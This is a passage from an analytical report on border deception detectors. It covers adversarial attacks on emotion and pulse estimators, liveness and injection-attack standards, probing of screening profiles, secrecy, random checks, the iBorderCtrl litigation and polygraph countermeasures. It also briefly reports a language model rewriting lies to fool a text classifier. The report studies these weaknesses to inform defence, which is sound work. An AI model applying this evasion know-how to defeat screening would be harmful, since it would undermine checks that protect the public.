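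They then trained the models to produce similar internal representations for clean and altered recordings, and adjusted the final classifier to leave more room for error. These changes raised accuracy under attack to between 29.6% and 34.0%, a large improvement, but guessing at random among the four emotions would be right about 25% of the time. They also reduced accuracy on clean recordings by about 3.5 percentage points, so an operator using this control would accept a slightly higher risk of ordinary error for every traveller in order to resist a few attackers.

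A recording counted as correct only if the model withstood all four attacks on it, but this strict scoring explains little of the drop in accuracy. For one of the hardened models, the most effective single attack left accuracy at 32.1%, compared with 29.6% when all four were counted.

Hardening protected keyword recognition better than emotion recognition. The same model still recognised 67.4% of spoken keywords under attack, down from 92.3%. A kiosk might therefore still recognise "yes" and "no" after its reading of the speaker's tone had become useless, and the transcript would look normal.

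As with the photographs, the attacker had full access to the model and altered the recording digitally. The experiment did not test the harder task of playing a sound near a kiosk's microphone. It also dealt with acted or expressed emotion, not deception. Because AVATAR compares each person's answers with their own baseline, it could miss an altered voice or flag it, depending on which answers had changed. Software that flattened the whole voice evenly would leave z-scores unchanged, just as general nervousness might.

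### Pulse from skin colour

Blood absorbs light, so skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. Software can estimate the pulse from these changes in an ordinary video, a technique called remote photoplethysmography. SensAI Veritas's Gateway presumably relies on something like it.

The most informative attack targeted pulse estimates, not deception scores. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) altered videos of 11 people to mislead a neural network that estimated the pulse, and to which they had full access. The videos came from a dataset made for research on deception, and the work had funding from Securiport, a border-security company. The estimated heart rate was closer to the rate the attackers had chosen than to the real one 99.9% of the time. The figure was still 92.9% when they made only changes that a light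 source could imitate and did not use the person's real pulse. Without an attack, the network's average error was about two beats a minute.

They also tried to produce a false pulse physically, by changing the light on the faces of four volunteers. The results depended heavily on the software:

| Pulse estimator | Average error without attack (beats a minute) | Average error under physical attack | Share of time the estimate was closer to the false rate |
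|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.06 | 26.9 | 29.8% |
| CHROM, a colour formula | 0.16 | 2.7 | 5.9% |
| POS, another colour formula | 0.07 | 102.8 | 93.0% |

Both formulas combine the red, green and blue in the video, and they were about equally accurate without an attack. CHROM's advantage under attack came largely from a filter that discards heart rates outside the plausible human range. When the researchers removed the filter, CHROM's error rose to 86 beats a minute. An operator couldn't have seen this difference between the formulas by testing them only on people who weren't attacking them.

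The figures in the last column are specific to this experiment, since one of the false rates was 300 beats a minute, well outside the normal range. The experiment also included only four people, all sitting still, and Speth and colleagues did not test whether a guard would notice the attack. They suggest combining several colour formulas, training estimators on attacked videos, or measuring the pulse with infrared cameras, which would be harder to spoof with visible light.

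A deception detector might not be fooled in the same way as a heart rate monitor. If it looks for a change in pulse when a target item appears, a steady false pulse could hide that change. If it uses heart rate variability, a pulse that is too regular might look abnormal. Speth and colleagues measured only the rate, so their experiment can't show which would happen.

### What a liveness check can tell

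Liveness checks test whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, a mask or a screen. They are the best-known form of presentation attack detection, the subject of the ISO/IEC 30107 standards. Testers report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. Testers should report the APCER for each type of attack, because an average that includes many crude fakes can hide one good fake that the system always accepts.

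Here, a presentation can be "bona fide" whether or not the person is honest. A smuggler who sits in front of the camera with his face uncovered and lies throughout the interview is still giving a bona fide presentation, and a system that rejected him would be making an error.

Presentation attack detection seems to work fairly well against the attacks it was designed for. Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium called it "fairly mature" in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*. Pulse-based liveness checks are weaker. They rely on masks and animated photographs having no blood flow, but Speth and colleagues gave a 3D-printed mask a false pulse, and two of the three estimators put it within two beats a minute of the chosen rate at least 99% of the time. The false signal was weaker than a live person's, which might help a better check to recognise it.

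Some deepfake detectors that look for a pulse in video may not be detecting one. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, tested this kind of detection on videos that software had made by animating a single photograph. A crude colour signal from the face gave an AUC of 0.998, while a program designed to extract the pulse gave only 0.87. The background of the picture, which has no pulse, did as well as the face. Adding an artificial pulse to the signals from the fakes raised the share that passed as real only from 2.0% to 2.5%. When Harraq filtered out rapid flicker instead, up to 97% passed.

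The detectors were evidently responding to flicker from the video generators. This can still catch their videos, but it could stop working with the next generator. It also makes the detectors unreliable for honest people. After training on one collection of videos, detectors that used the colour of the face labelled more than 99% of the real videos in another collection as fake. An airport that installed such a check might reject nearly everyone whose camera differed from those in the training data.

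One of Harraq's experiments is especially relevant to travellers who keep their own faces. It used two animation programs to regenerate 199 real videos, each from its own footage, so that the person, scene and movement stayed the same. When the programs animated a single frame, the detector distinguished the copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.93. When one of the programs reconstructed every frame from itself, the AUC was 0.58, with a 95% range of 0.47 to 0.71, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Someone who lightly edits a genuine recording may therefore leave much less of a trace than someone who animates a photograph. However, the reconstruction didn't change the behaviour shown in the videos, and an edit large enough to matter might be easier to detect.

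A more demanding check would test whether a person's signals fit together. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) takes videos of people with measured pulses, makes face-swapped and motion-transferred versions, and examines whether these keep the normal relationship between pulse and facial behaviour. Such a check might expose someone who has altered the face but not the pulse, though it would be less useful if both came from the same calm stand-in.

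### Detecting injected video

An injected video can be a genuine recording of a live person made earlier, so a liveness check that examines only the picture may not detect it. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards don't cover this case. They list nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system but deal only with what a person presents to the sensor, as CEN explains in its specification.

CEN published the specification CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024 for an initial period of three years. It separates controls against the method of injection, such as checks for signs that software is posing as a camera, from controls against the injected material, such as checks for traces of synthesis in the video. Evaluators rate an attack by factors including the time, expertise and equipment it takes, and also measure how often the system rejects genuine users. The specification does not cover cryptographic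 protection.

International work is less advanced. ISO and its partner organisation IEC are preparing a counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, which ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists as a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) says publication is planned for 2027, while Allgrove said in February 2026 that a mature standard was almost two years away. ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* lists a separate standard for testing deepfake detection at an even earlier stage.

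Laboratories have begun certifying products against the European specification, and Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* lists several from the autumn of 2026. Buyers may find the certificates hard to interpret. Biometric Update's *Paravision proposes Kantara discussion group on biometric injection attacks* reports that Paravision, a biometrics company, proposed the group because it sees "no shared way of talking about injection attacks". The certified products verify identity, so even a clear certificate would help a border agency assess only the video connection, not the deception score.

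It is hard to say how common injection is. Two Biometric Update articles cite the same market report but give conflicting forecasts. *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* gives a total of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028. *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* gives just over 300 million in 2028, after growth of 57% a year. At that growth rate, the total through 2028 would be only about 830 million. Neither figure is about deception detectors or reliable enough to use in planning a checkpoint.

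### Trusted cameras, signatures and supervision

Other controls protect the recording without judging whether it looks real. A trusted capture device is a camera that can prove cryptographically that it is a particular device running unaltered software. Biometric Update reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider this possible in the camera's built-in software but unlikely to become mandatory soon. An operator can choose the camera for its own kiosk, but if it required a trusted device for screening at home, it would have to turn away many travellers, because many consumer webcams lack this protection.

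Signed data carries a digital signature, a code that anyone can use to check whether the data has changed since it was signed. If the camera signs each recording, this check will fail when an attacker later replaces the video. But an app on the traveller's computer that signs whatever it receives may put a valid signature on injected video.

Supervised capture, in which a member of staff watches the interview and the operator controls the equipment, makes masks, screens and helpers much harder to use. Injection needs separate attention, because staff at a border post can see the traveller but not the data connection. Biometric Update notes that border systems resist presentation attacks better than most but may be more exposed to injection as they send more data over networks.

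| Control | What it can establish | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack detection | A live person, not a mask or screen, is in front of the camera | That person's behaviour, or a video injected behind the camera |
| Injection attack detection | The system found no sign that someone had replaced the recording | Anything the camera really recorded |
| Trusted capture device | A known camera with unaltered software made the recording | Whatever was in front of the camera |
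| Signed data | Nobody has changed the recording since it was signed | Anything that happened before signing |
| Supervised capture | Staff saw a real person using the operator's equipment | Changes that staff can't see |

The controls complement one another, so a kiosk could use all of them, whereas a home interview has to rely mostly on detection software.

### The price of a low acceptance rate

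Innovatrics, which sells identity verification software, had CLR Labs test its product for Apple phones against the European specification. According to Biometric Update, the laboratory found that the product accepted 0% of attacks as genuine (its APCER) and wrongly flagged 1.3% of genuine attempts as attacks (its BPCER).

Suppose 10,000 genuine travellers use a system with these error rates, and ten others inject a false video. Compare it with an invented, more lenient setting that accepts 10% of attacks and rejects 0.2% of genuine travellers:

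| Setting | Attacks accepted (of 10) | Genuine travellers rejected (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (the measured rates) | 0 | 130 |
| Lenient (invented rates) | 1 | 20 |

The strict setting stops one more attack and rejects 110 more genuine travellers. Of the 140 people it rejects, 130 have done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable if they only have to repeat the interview at a staffed desk. But treating a rejection as evidence of lying would be unreasonable, since a weak connection or an unusual phone could have caused it.

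If a laboratory makes 100 attempts and none succeeds, the true acceptance rate for that kind of attack could be as high as 3%. With 300 failed attempts, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Biometric Update doesn't give the number of attempts behind the zero, and more attempts wouldn't show how the product handles types of attack that the laboratory didn't try.

Neither setting improves the deception detector itself. iBorderCtrl's detector was wrong about a quarter of the time on new people. With a detector like that, an operator could protect the video perfectly and most of the screening system's errors would remain.

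### A live person with a false pulse

None of these controls can show whether the live person in front of the camera has manipulated their own behaviour. A traveller at a staffed kiosk can show a real face to a trusted camera that signs everything it records, but may have rehearsed an even tone of voice or taken a drug to slow their pulse. The identity check, the liveness check and the signature would all still give the correct result.

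Speth's four volunteers are a more extreme case, because their bodies were behaving normally. They wore no masks, and nobody had tampered with the camera or the video. Changing the light on a live face to mislead the system is a presentation attack by ISO/IEC's definition, but a check that looks only for masks and screens would miss it. The camera recorded the colour of each face accurately, yet one of the heart-rate estimators was wrong by more than 100 beats a minute.

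## Repeated attempts, secrecy and random checks

A traveller who never sees a score still knows whether an officer stopped them. One trip reveals very little, but someone who crosses often, or a group that sends many people, can collect enough results to learn something about the detector. How much they learn depends on whether the detector's mistakes are mostly random or mostly tied to who the traveller is.

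### What a pass reveals

Suppose a detector misses a quarter of liars, roughly as iBorderCtrl's did in its small test on new people. If its errors are independent, so that each interview is like a fresh roll of the dice, the chance that a liar passes at least once in three attempts is

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$$

This can happen through ordinary error, without any manipulation. But the same liar has a 75% chance of being referred on the first attempt, and a smuggler with drugs in the suitcase may not get a second. Repeated attempts help a liar most where failure has few consequences, for example if an operator lets people retake an interview at home.

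The errors may instead be stable, so that the same quarter of people pass every time they lie and the rest are always caught. Trying again then doesn't help an individual, but a group can look for members who pass.

Sending members on innocent trips is a poor way to find those who can lie without being flagged, if the detector really responds to lying. Members tell the truth on an innocent trip, so a pass shows only that the detector didn't wrongly flag them. If the detector passes 75% of honest people and 25% of liars, a member who has passed once while honest has at most a one in three chance (0.25/0.75) of passing with a lie, compared with one in four before. Several honest passes could reveal more by ruling out members who passed the first time by luck.

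A trial run reveals much more when the detector is weak and responds to the person instead of the lie. If a detector reacted only to someone's gender or usual rate of blinking, it would give the same result on the trial run and the real trip, so the group could send whoever had passed. No published experiment appears to have measured how often a person gets the same result on a second visit, so operators can't tell whether their detector has this weakness.

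### The Carnival Booth argument

The best-known argument about trial runs concerns the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which US airlines began using in the late 1990s. CAPS compared passengers' ticket-purchase histories with a secret profile and flagged those with the highest scores for extra checks, along with a few people picked at random. It did not estimate whether anyone was lying, and the score depended only on the passenger, not on what was in their bag.

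Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that keeping the profile secret offered little protection, because passengers notice when staff unpack their bags or send them to a separate line. A terrorist group could send unarmed members on flights, see which ones the system did not flag, and choose an attacker from among them.

Suppose an airport can search 8 of every 100 travellers. It can use all eight searches on people picked at random, or it can search six people flagged by the profile and pick the other two at random from the remaining 94. The table shows an attacker's chance of a search:

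| Attacker | 6 flagged and 2 random | 8 random |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be unflagged | 2% | 8% |
| Flagged as often as anyone else (6%) | 8% | 8% |
| Has a 50% chance of being flagged | 51% | 8% |

Profiling does better than random selection whenever it flags the attacker with a probability above about 6%. Even a useless profile reaches about that level, since it flags 6% of everyone. Random selection does better only if attackers are less likely than ordinary passengers to match the profile, and a group that has successfully probed the system can arrange this.

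Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that extra screening catches 75% of armed attackers and standard screening 25%, figures they chose arbitrarily. On these assumptions, random selection catches 29% of attackers, and the profile catches 26% of those who know that it doesn't flag them. The loss from probing is small because, in both systems, standard screening catches most of the attackers who are caught.

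They also simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile version and number of trial flights. Once the group required members to complete four flights without being flagged before using them in an attack, CAPS did worse than random selection. Once it required six, the profile added nothing. Better profiles made little difference to these results, but they would make it harder for the group to find suitable members. In one version, attackers averaged 70 points out of 100 and other passengers 20, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. By a rough calculation, only about one recruit in six would avoid being flagged, so the group would have to find and expose many more people.

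### Replies to the argument

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, pointed out that this result assumes the group has an unlimited supply of members, the ratings stay constant between the trial and the attack, and the system rates each member independently. But members of one group may share contacts or travel habits that lead the system to flag them together. The argument also ignores deterrence, since a group that learns it will probably fail may give up.

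They illustrate deterrence with a lone attacker who has a 60% chance of being flagged. Extra screening would stop him 85% of the time and standard screening 20% of the time, and he will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without a trial run, that chance is

$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 41\%$$

so he attacks. If he makes a trial run and the system flags him, he learns that his chance is only 15% and stays at home. If it doesn't flag him, he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack is now 0.4 × 0.80, or 32%. Probing has made the attack less likely to succeed, because it has scared off an attacker who might have got through.

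This example depends heavily on his being alone. If a second member with an independent rating can take his place, the chance that at least one escapes a flag is 64%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett point out that probing can also discourage groups when the numbers are different. Probing seems most dangerous when a group can spare many people and least dangerous when it has only one or two.

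The attacks of 11 September 2001 give some support to both sides. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite reports that the hijackers had rehearsed on the flights they later attacked. CAPS nevertheless flagged six of the 19, or 32%, far above the 6% needed for profiling to beat random selection in the example. But the extra screening stopped none of them. Martonosi and Barnett suggest that the hijackers may not have tried to avoid selection, because they knew that extra screening posed no threat to their plan.

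Better screening for everyone would avoid this problem. If standard screening stops a share $p_1$ of attackers, extra screening stops a share $p_2$, and the profile flags a share $C$, then, ignoring random selection, the checkpoint stops

$$Q = p_1 + C(p_2 - p_1)$$

Martonosi and Barnett's guesses are 20% for $p_1$ and 50% for both $p_2$ and $C$, which makes $Q$ 35%. A baggage scanner that improved both kinds of screening ($p_1$ and $p_2$) by five percentage points would raise $Q$ by five points, while improving the profile ($C$) by five points would raise it by only 1.5 points. The same reasoning applies to a checkpoint that uses a deception detector to decide whom to search, because a better scanner also works on smugglers who have fooled the detector.

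### Random checks that an attacker can plan for

In a Stackelberg game, a model from game theory, one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. In the security version, the defender chooses the probability of each check, and the attacker learns these probabilities but not the result of the next draw. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes this model as a good fit for many real situations. The defender looks for probabilities that work well even against the attacker's best response, so the plan doesn't fail if the probabilities leak.

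Los Angeles International Airport has used a system called ARMOR since 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshal service has used a similar scheduler since 2009, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016). These deployments show that randomised plans are practical at large sites, but not how many attackers they stop.

In the example of eight searches, an attacker who knows the profile and can choose any member of a group will send someone it doesn't flag. The best response to that attacker is to make all eight searches random. But most smugglers may be less organised. If the profile flags half of the attackers who haven't probed it, using it still leads to more attackers being searched on average than random selection does, unless about 88% of attackers already know it misses them. An operator might reasonably keep the profile for ordinary smugglers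 and reserve some random searches for organised groups. The right mix depends on how much worse an attack by an organised group would be.

In passenger screening, attackers can also choose when to arrive. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes threat screening games, which are models in which an attacker poses as a passenger and picks a busy period. If officers skip random checks whenever the queue gets long, an attacker can avoid them by waiting for a long queue. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as a trade-off between the risk of missing an attacker and the delay to everyone else, and lets the operator decide how much weight to give each.

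A random check also loses its value if the traveller learns the result of the draw too early. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* discusses a warning that the bar code on some boarding passes revealed whether the passenger would get a full or a limited check. It proposes making the draw at the checkpoint, with a pair of dice if necessary. If travellers are interviewed at home, the system should therefore not select anyone for a random search until they reach the border.

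### What secrecy can protect

The argument for secrecy is that attackers can use knowledge of a screening system to evade it. The US government withheld the details of CAPS because, it said, publishing them would make the system easy to defeat. Experiments on deception detectors partly support this argument. When a language model rewrote lies, the accuracy of Kleinberg's word-count classifier fell to chance only if the language model knew which features the classifier used.

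But secrets of this kind are hard to keep. Chakrabarti and Strauss worked out how CAPS operated from news reports, interviews, leaks in the congressional record and prototypes by companies bidding for later versions. The Secure 1000, a body scanner, had been evaluated in secret, but researchers found a government-surplus machine on eBay, according to UC San Diego. Laboratory tests showed that it could not withstand attackers who studied it and adapted. The researchers proposed procedures that would reduce its blind spots but not remove them. Earlier testing by outsiders might have revealed the blind spots before operators relied on the scanner.

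In theory, secrecy can also increase a classifier's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers designed to allow for people changing their data to get a better result. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error when such a classifier is hidden instead of published, and shows when this error is positive. Hiding the classifier makes people guess how it works, so the developer finds it harder to predict their responses and allow for them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that when people learn from earlier classifiers, hiding the current one similarly worsens the guaranteed limit on the number of mistakes.

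These results may not apply to smugglers. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) concludes that a developer gains more from being open about random choices when people's interests partly match the developer's, and more from hiding them when facing a pure adversary. An honest traveller and a border agency both want the system to recognise honesty, while a smuggler wants it to mistake deception for honesty. The models also typically assume that the developer eventually learns who was classified wrongly, but a border agency often doesn't find out.

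Secrecy also affects honest travellers unequally. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work in which people learned about a hidden rule from the results of others like them, and groups with less access to such results got unfair outcomes. A family on its first trip has no earlier results to learn from, whereas a smuggling network can pool the experience of dozens of couriers.

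An operator has to keep the next random draw secret, and there is a good case for protecting the trained model, because an attacker with a copy can practise on it. Publishing error rates is less risky, because a smuggler who knows that a detector misses a quarter of liars still doesn't know how to avoid detection. Publication could weaken deterrence if smugglers had assumed that the detector was better, but an operator who withholds the rates for that reason is also asking honest travellers and taxpayers to trust a system they can't check.

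### The iBorderCtrl documents in court

The main legal dispute over the secrecy of a deception detector was about business interests, not the risk of manipulation. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and politician, asked for the iBorderCtrl project's internal documents, including its ethics reports, system design and progress reports. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the project's grant, released parts of some documents and withheld the rest. It relied on an exception in the EU's access rules that protects commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

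In *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), case T-158/19, the General Court of the European Union partly annulled that decision. The agency had failed to deal with the request for documents about the project's authorisation. It had also withheld general material that was not the companies' know-how, such as summaries of the law and descriptions of technology already on the market. But the court let the agency withhold information about the project's own tools and methods, because competitors could profit from it. One of the protected documents analysed false positives and false negatives.

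Breyer had also argued that information technology is safe enough to use only if outsiders can examine its code and test it for weaknesses. The court treated this as part of his claim that the companies had no commercial interests worth protecting, and rejected that claim. It did not decide whether publication would make the detector easier or harder to manipulate.

The court recognised a public interest in an informed, democratic debate about whether such technologies are desirable and deserve public money. But it held that, because iBorderCtrl was a research project, people could base this debate on the results the project had to publish.

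On appeal, in case C-135/22 P, Breyer no longer disputed that some of the documents contained protected commercial information. He argued only that the public interest outweighed it. According to the law firm summary *Breyer Case* by DeBandt, the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 but found two legal errors in the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had wrongly counted the access rights of EU institutions and governments as a safeguard for the public's interest, even though what they receive stays confidential. It had also wrongly dismissed concerns about fundamental rights on the ground that the participants were obliged to respect those rights. Neither error changed the outcome, because both concerned supplementary arguments.

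In practice, the weakest part of the courts' solution is its reliance on published results. The project never disclosed its pilot results and may never have calculated an error rate for them. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, his own account of the dispute, the EU's home affairs commissioner conceded that the project had not evaluated how many respondents the system classified as liars, how often it was wrong or whether it made more errors for some groups. Disclosing the results might have shown much earlier that these figures were missing.

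During the case, Breyer removed the black bars from the project's communication plan and published the full text. The General Court criticised him for not waiting for its judgment and made him pay the costs this caused. The plan didn't reveal how to fool the detector, but the leak shows that secrecy can depend on how well an office redacts a file.

### What each control costs honest travellers

Withholding scores deprives an attacker of the feedback that helped the language model in Pfründer's experiment. A traveller who learns only the outcome can't tell whether a change in behaviour helped slightly. The protection is limited, since *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) shows that yes-or-no outputs can be enough to construct images that fool a face detector. Honest travellers also lose the information they need to challenge a mistake, unless they file a legal request, as The Intercept's reporter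 did.

Random referral creates uncertainty only for travellers who are searched. In the example with six flagged travellers and two random ones, a person sent for a search has a 75% chance of having been flagged. Someone who isn't searched knows for certain that they weren't flagged, which is the result a probing group wants. To make that result uncertain, the operator would have to let some flagged people through without a search, and would then miss some of the liars it had detected.

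Rotating the questions makes it harder to reuse a prepared answer, but a group can gradually collect the questions. If each interview uses ten questions drawn at random from a hundred, twenty interviews will reveal about 88 of them on average. There seems to be no published test of how well rotation protects a deception detector. Some questions will also be harder than others for honest people, so an operator who has tested the detector with one set can't assume the same false positive rate with another. Two honest travellers may also face different risks of referral depending on which questions they are asked.

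Limiting travellers to one attempt per trip cuts a liar's chance of passing from the 58% in the first example to 25%. The limit has to count abandoned interviews, so an honest traveller whose connection fails may need to go to a staffed desk. It does little against a group that sends a different person each time.

To enforce a limit on attempts, the operator has to keep sensitive records linking each person's attempts, and it may be tempted to use that history as evidence. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 25% of honest travellers. If its errors are independent, a commuter who crosses ten times without lying has a 94% chance of being flagged at least once, so "flagged before" describes almost every honest commuter. If the errors are consistent for each person, the same quarter of honest people are flagged on every crossing, and the tenth flag is no better evidence than the first. Using the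 history as evidence can therefore turn one mistake into lasting suspicion.

Threat-based selection has a similar effect even without stored records, because a person whose characteristics don't change may be searched repeatedly. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) cites a 2009 analysis by Press, which found that uniform random checks can beat some threat-weighted ones because repeated searches of the same people use up capacity. The paper adds that this may matter less at a venue, where anyone could become a threat at any time.

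Random referral spreads the burden of searches evenly and works regardless of how someone fooled the detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 travellers, iBorderCtrl's detector flagged about 232 honest people and missed 13 liars. Searching a random 2% of those it passed would mean searching only about 14 more honest people, but it would reach a missed liar only about once in every 4,000 travellers. A 2% risk is also unlikely to deter a determined smuggler. To catch half of the liars that a detector misses, an operator would have to search half of the people it passes, so the detector would save very little work.

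## Recognising manipulation without accusing honest travellers

Random checks reach some people who have fooled a detector, but an operator could also look for the manipulation itself. A traveller whose gaze was oddly even, or whose answers all came after the same pause, would trigger a warning whatever their deception score. Polygraph examiners have long worked this way. Honts, Amato and Gordon quote an Ohio highway patrol sergeant who told a court in 1999 that trying to defeat the test is "only done for one reason, and that's to cover deception".

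The sergeant assumed that examiners can tell when someone is using a tactic and that honest people don't use tactics. The experiments give good reason to doubt both assumptions.

### What would set off a warning

Someone who tenses a muscle to enlarge a response may move or shift their weight slightly. Electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles, can detect tension that isn't visible, but it normally requires electrodes on the skin. For a kiosk, Schuetzler suggested a force plate under the traveller's feet.

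Measuring gaze and timing needs no extra equipment if the kiosk already has an eye tracker and a microphone. Software could measure how much a traveller's viewing time varies between pictures, or how much the delay before each answer varies. Very little variation might mean the traveller is following a rule. A long delay before every answer might mean they are controlling their replies.

Another option is to look for signals that don't fit together, such as a racing pulse and a perfectly calm voice. Let $x$ and $y$ be a traveller's scores on two signals, in standard deviations from the average. Let $r$ be the correlation between the signals, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The mismatch is

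$$m = \frac{y - r x}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

The mismatch score divides the gap between the second signal and the value predicted from the first by the usual size of that gap. Suppose a traveller's pulse is two standard deviations above average and their vocal pitch is exactly average. If the correlation $r$ between the two signals is 0.9, the score is −4.1, which would be very rare without interference. If $r$ is 0.3, the score is −0.6, which is ordinary. The check therefore needs signals that normally move closely together. But sensor fusion works best with unrelated signals, so a pair of sensors that is good for one purpose will tend to be poor for the other.

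### Examiners who looked for tactics

Honts and Hodes (1983), in *The Detection of Physical Countermeasures*, tested whether polygraph examiners could recognise physical tactics. They ran two mock-crime experiments with 105 students in total, some of whom had learned such tactics. The main examiner knew which tactics to expect and how many students would use them, an advantage that examiners in the field lack.

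In the second experiment, the examiner recognised 53% of the trained students after watching them and glancing at their charts, but he wrongly suspected 27% of the innocent students and 37% of the untrained guilty students. With 19 students in each group, differences of this size could easily be chance. In the first experiment, two examiners judged the same charts and barely agreed on who was using a tactic.

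The successful tactics were also the hardest to spot. Five of the trained students in the second experiment passed the polygraph test, and the examiner had noticed only one of them using the tactics. He had noticed six of the seven whom the test classified as deceptive. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a warning of this kind would mostly catch people the test already catches.

Honts, Amato and Gordon got an even worse result with three instructors from the Pentagon's polygraph school. The instructors rated how likely it was that each of the 192 volunteers had used a tactic, and their ratings were unrelated to what the volunteers later reported. They gave only 44 clear verdicts that someone had used a tactic. Of these, 21 concerned innocent people, about as many as random selection would be expected to give, since half of the volunteers were innocent.

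Muscle sensors may detect physical tactics better than examiners do. The National Academies cite a 1987 electromyography experiment by Honts, Raskin and Kircher as early evidence that these tactics are detectable. They also mention some evidence that motion sensors can detect specific tactics, but in 2003 they considered the general value of such sensors a matter of conjecture.

A sensor needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Suppose it identifies 90% of the people who tense a muscle on purpose and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 20 of 1,000 travellers use the tactic, the sensor will flag 18 of them and 49 of the other 980. Abrams and Davidson (1988), in *Counter-Countermeasures in Polygraph Testing*, tried an activity sensor on three people who made 23 movements on instruction. A trial like that can show whether a sensor registers movement, but not how often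 ordinary fidgeting would set it off.

Muscle sensors would also miss the most common tactics. Volunteers in the experiment by Honts, Amato and Gordon mostly reported mental tactics, such as imagining they were somewhere else. Physical tactics other than altered breathing were the rarest. The National Academies found no evidence that examiners can detect mental tactics.

### Cameras and eye trackers

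The evidence on contactless sensors is thinner and mostly indirect. Schuetzler suggested a force plate for future research but had not tested it. Celniak and colleagues kept every eye-tracking recording but not every polygraph recording. Some participants could still have manipulated their gaze.

An even gaze is a doubtful warning sign because innocent people can have one too. In Milosavljević's experiment, guilty students looked at the relevant picture for about as long as students who knew nothing about the theft, so a warning based on viewing time would have flagged both groups or neither. The order and regularity of glances might distinguish them better, but a single rule is unlikely to cover every tactic. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* (2026) notes that people move their eyes differently when they conceal something than when they pretend that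 something else is true.

Some attempts at manipulation might show up in the ordinary deception score, so an operator wouldn't need a separate warning for those. When Twyman's students tried to control everything, for example, their pupils responded more strongly to the bomb.

### How many honest people use tactics

The most relevant figures for a kiosk come from the two experiments by Proudfoot and colleagues, in which most of the 191 students had packed a fake bomb. The kiosk asked whether they recognised various faces, banned items and names of criminal organisations, and those with the bomb had to hide what they knew about the plot. Afterwards, all the students answered a survey about whether they had used any tactics to appear truthful.

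| Students | Number | Reported a tactic |
|---|---|---|
| With something to hide | 122 | 49.2% |
| With nothing to hide | 69 | 14.5% |
| Saw images related to the plot | 79 | 53.2% |
| Saw only unrelated images | 112 | 25.0% |
| Kiosk explained what it measured | 114 | 44.7% |
| No explanation | 77 | 24.7% |

These groups overlap, so Proudfoot and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the three influences. Having something to hide multiplied the odds of using a tactic by 2.6, seeing related images by 2.9, and getting an explanation by 3.3. (Odds are the chance of using a tactic divided by the chance of not using one.) The effect of having something to hide was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

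According to the model, about 8% of honest students would use a tactic without an explanation and 22% with one. For guilty students who saw related images, the figures are 40% and 68%. The explanation makes tactics more common in both groups but weaker evidence of guilt, because these guilty students go from being five times as likely as honest students to use one to about three times as likely. An operator who tells travellers what the system measures should expect more honest people to set off the warning.

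These results depend on what students chose to report. Some may have hidden a tactic, and others may have counted something they would have done anyway. The students also had little to lose, whereas a real traveller might try harder. Only ten honest students reported a tactic, so the 14.5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 25%.

Proudfoot and colleagues suggest that the type of tactic people use might help to separate honest people from liars. In the second experiment, looking at every picture for the same time made up 28% of the tactics that honest students reported, but only 5% of those reported by guilty students who saw unrelated images. Controlling the delay before answering made up none of the honest students' tactics and 19% of the guilty students'. But the percentages imply that the honest group named only about 11 tactics and the guilty group about 21. The 28% would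 then be three mentions and the 5% one, which is far too few to base a rule on.

The share of truthful people who use countermeasures varies widely between polygraph experiments. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, found no innocent participants who used them. Otter-Henderson and Honts (2001), in *Spontaneous countermeasures during polygraph examinations*, had 80 adults fill in a mock job application, half of them with two false details. Countermeasures were reported by 77.5% of those who lied and 30% of those who told the truth. In the experiment by Honts, Amato and Gordon, the figures were 89.6% for those who lied and 45.8% for those who told the truth.

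Honest people can have sensible reasons for using tactics to pass a deception test. The National Academies mention people who fear that their nerves will make them fail, and people who don't want to risk their careers on an imperfect test.

### One correct flag in 300

Suppose 100,000 travellers pass through a checkpoint, 100 of them are lying, and a detector flags everyone who uses a tactic and nobody else. The table applies the rates from the three experiments in which honest people used tactics.

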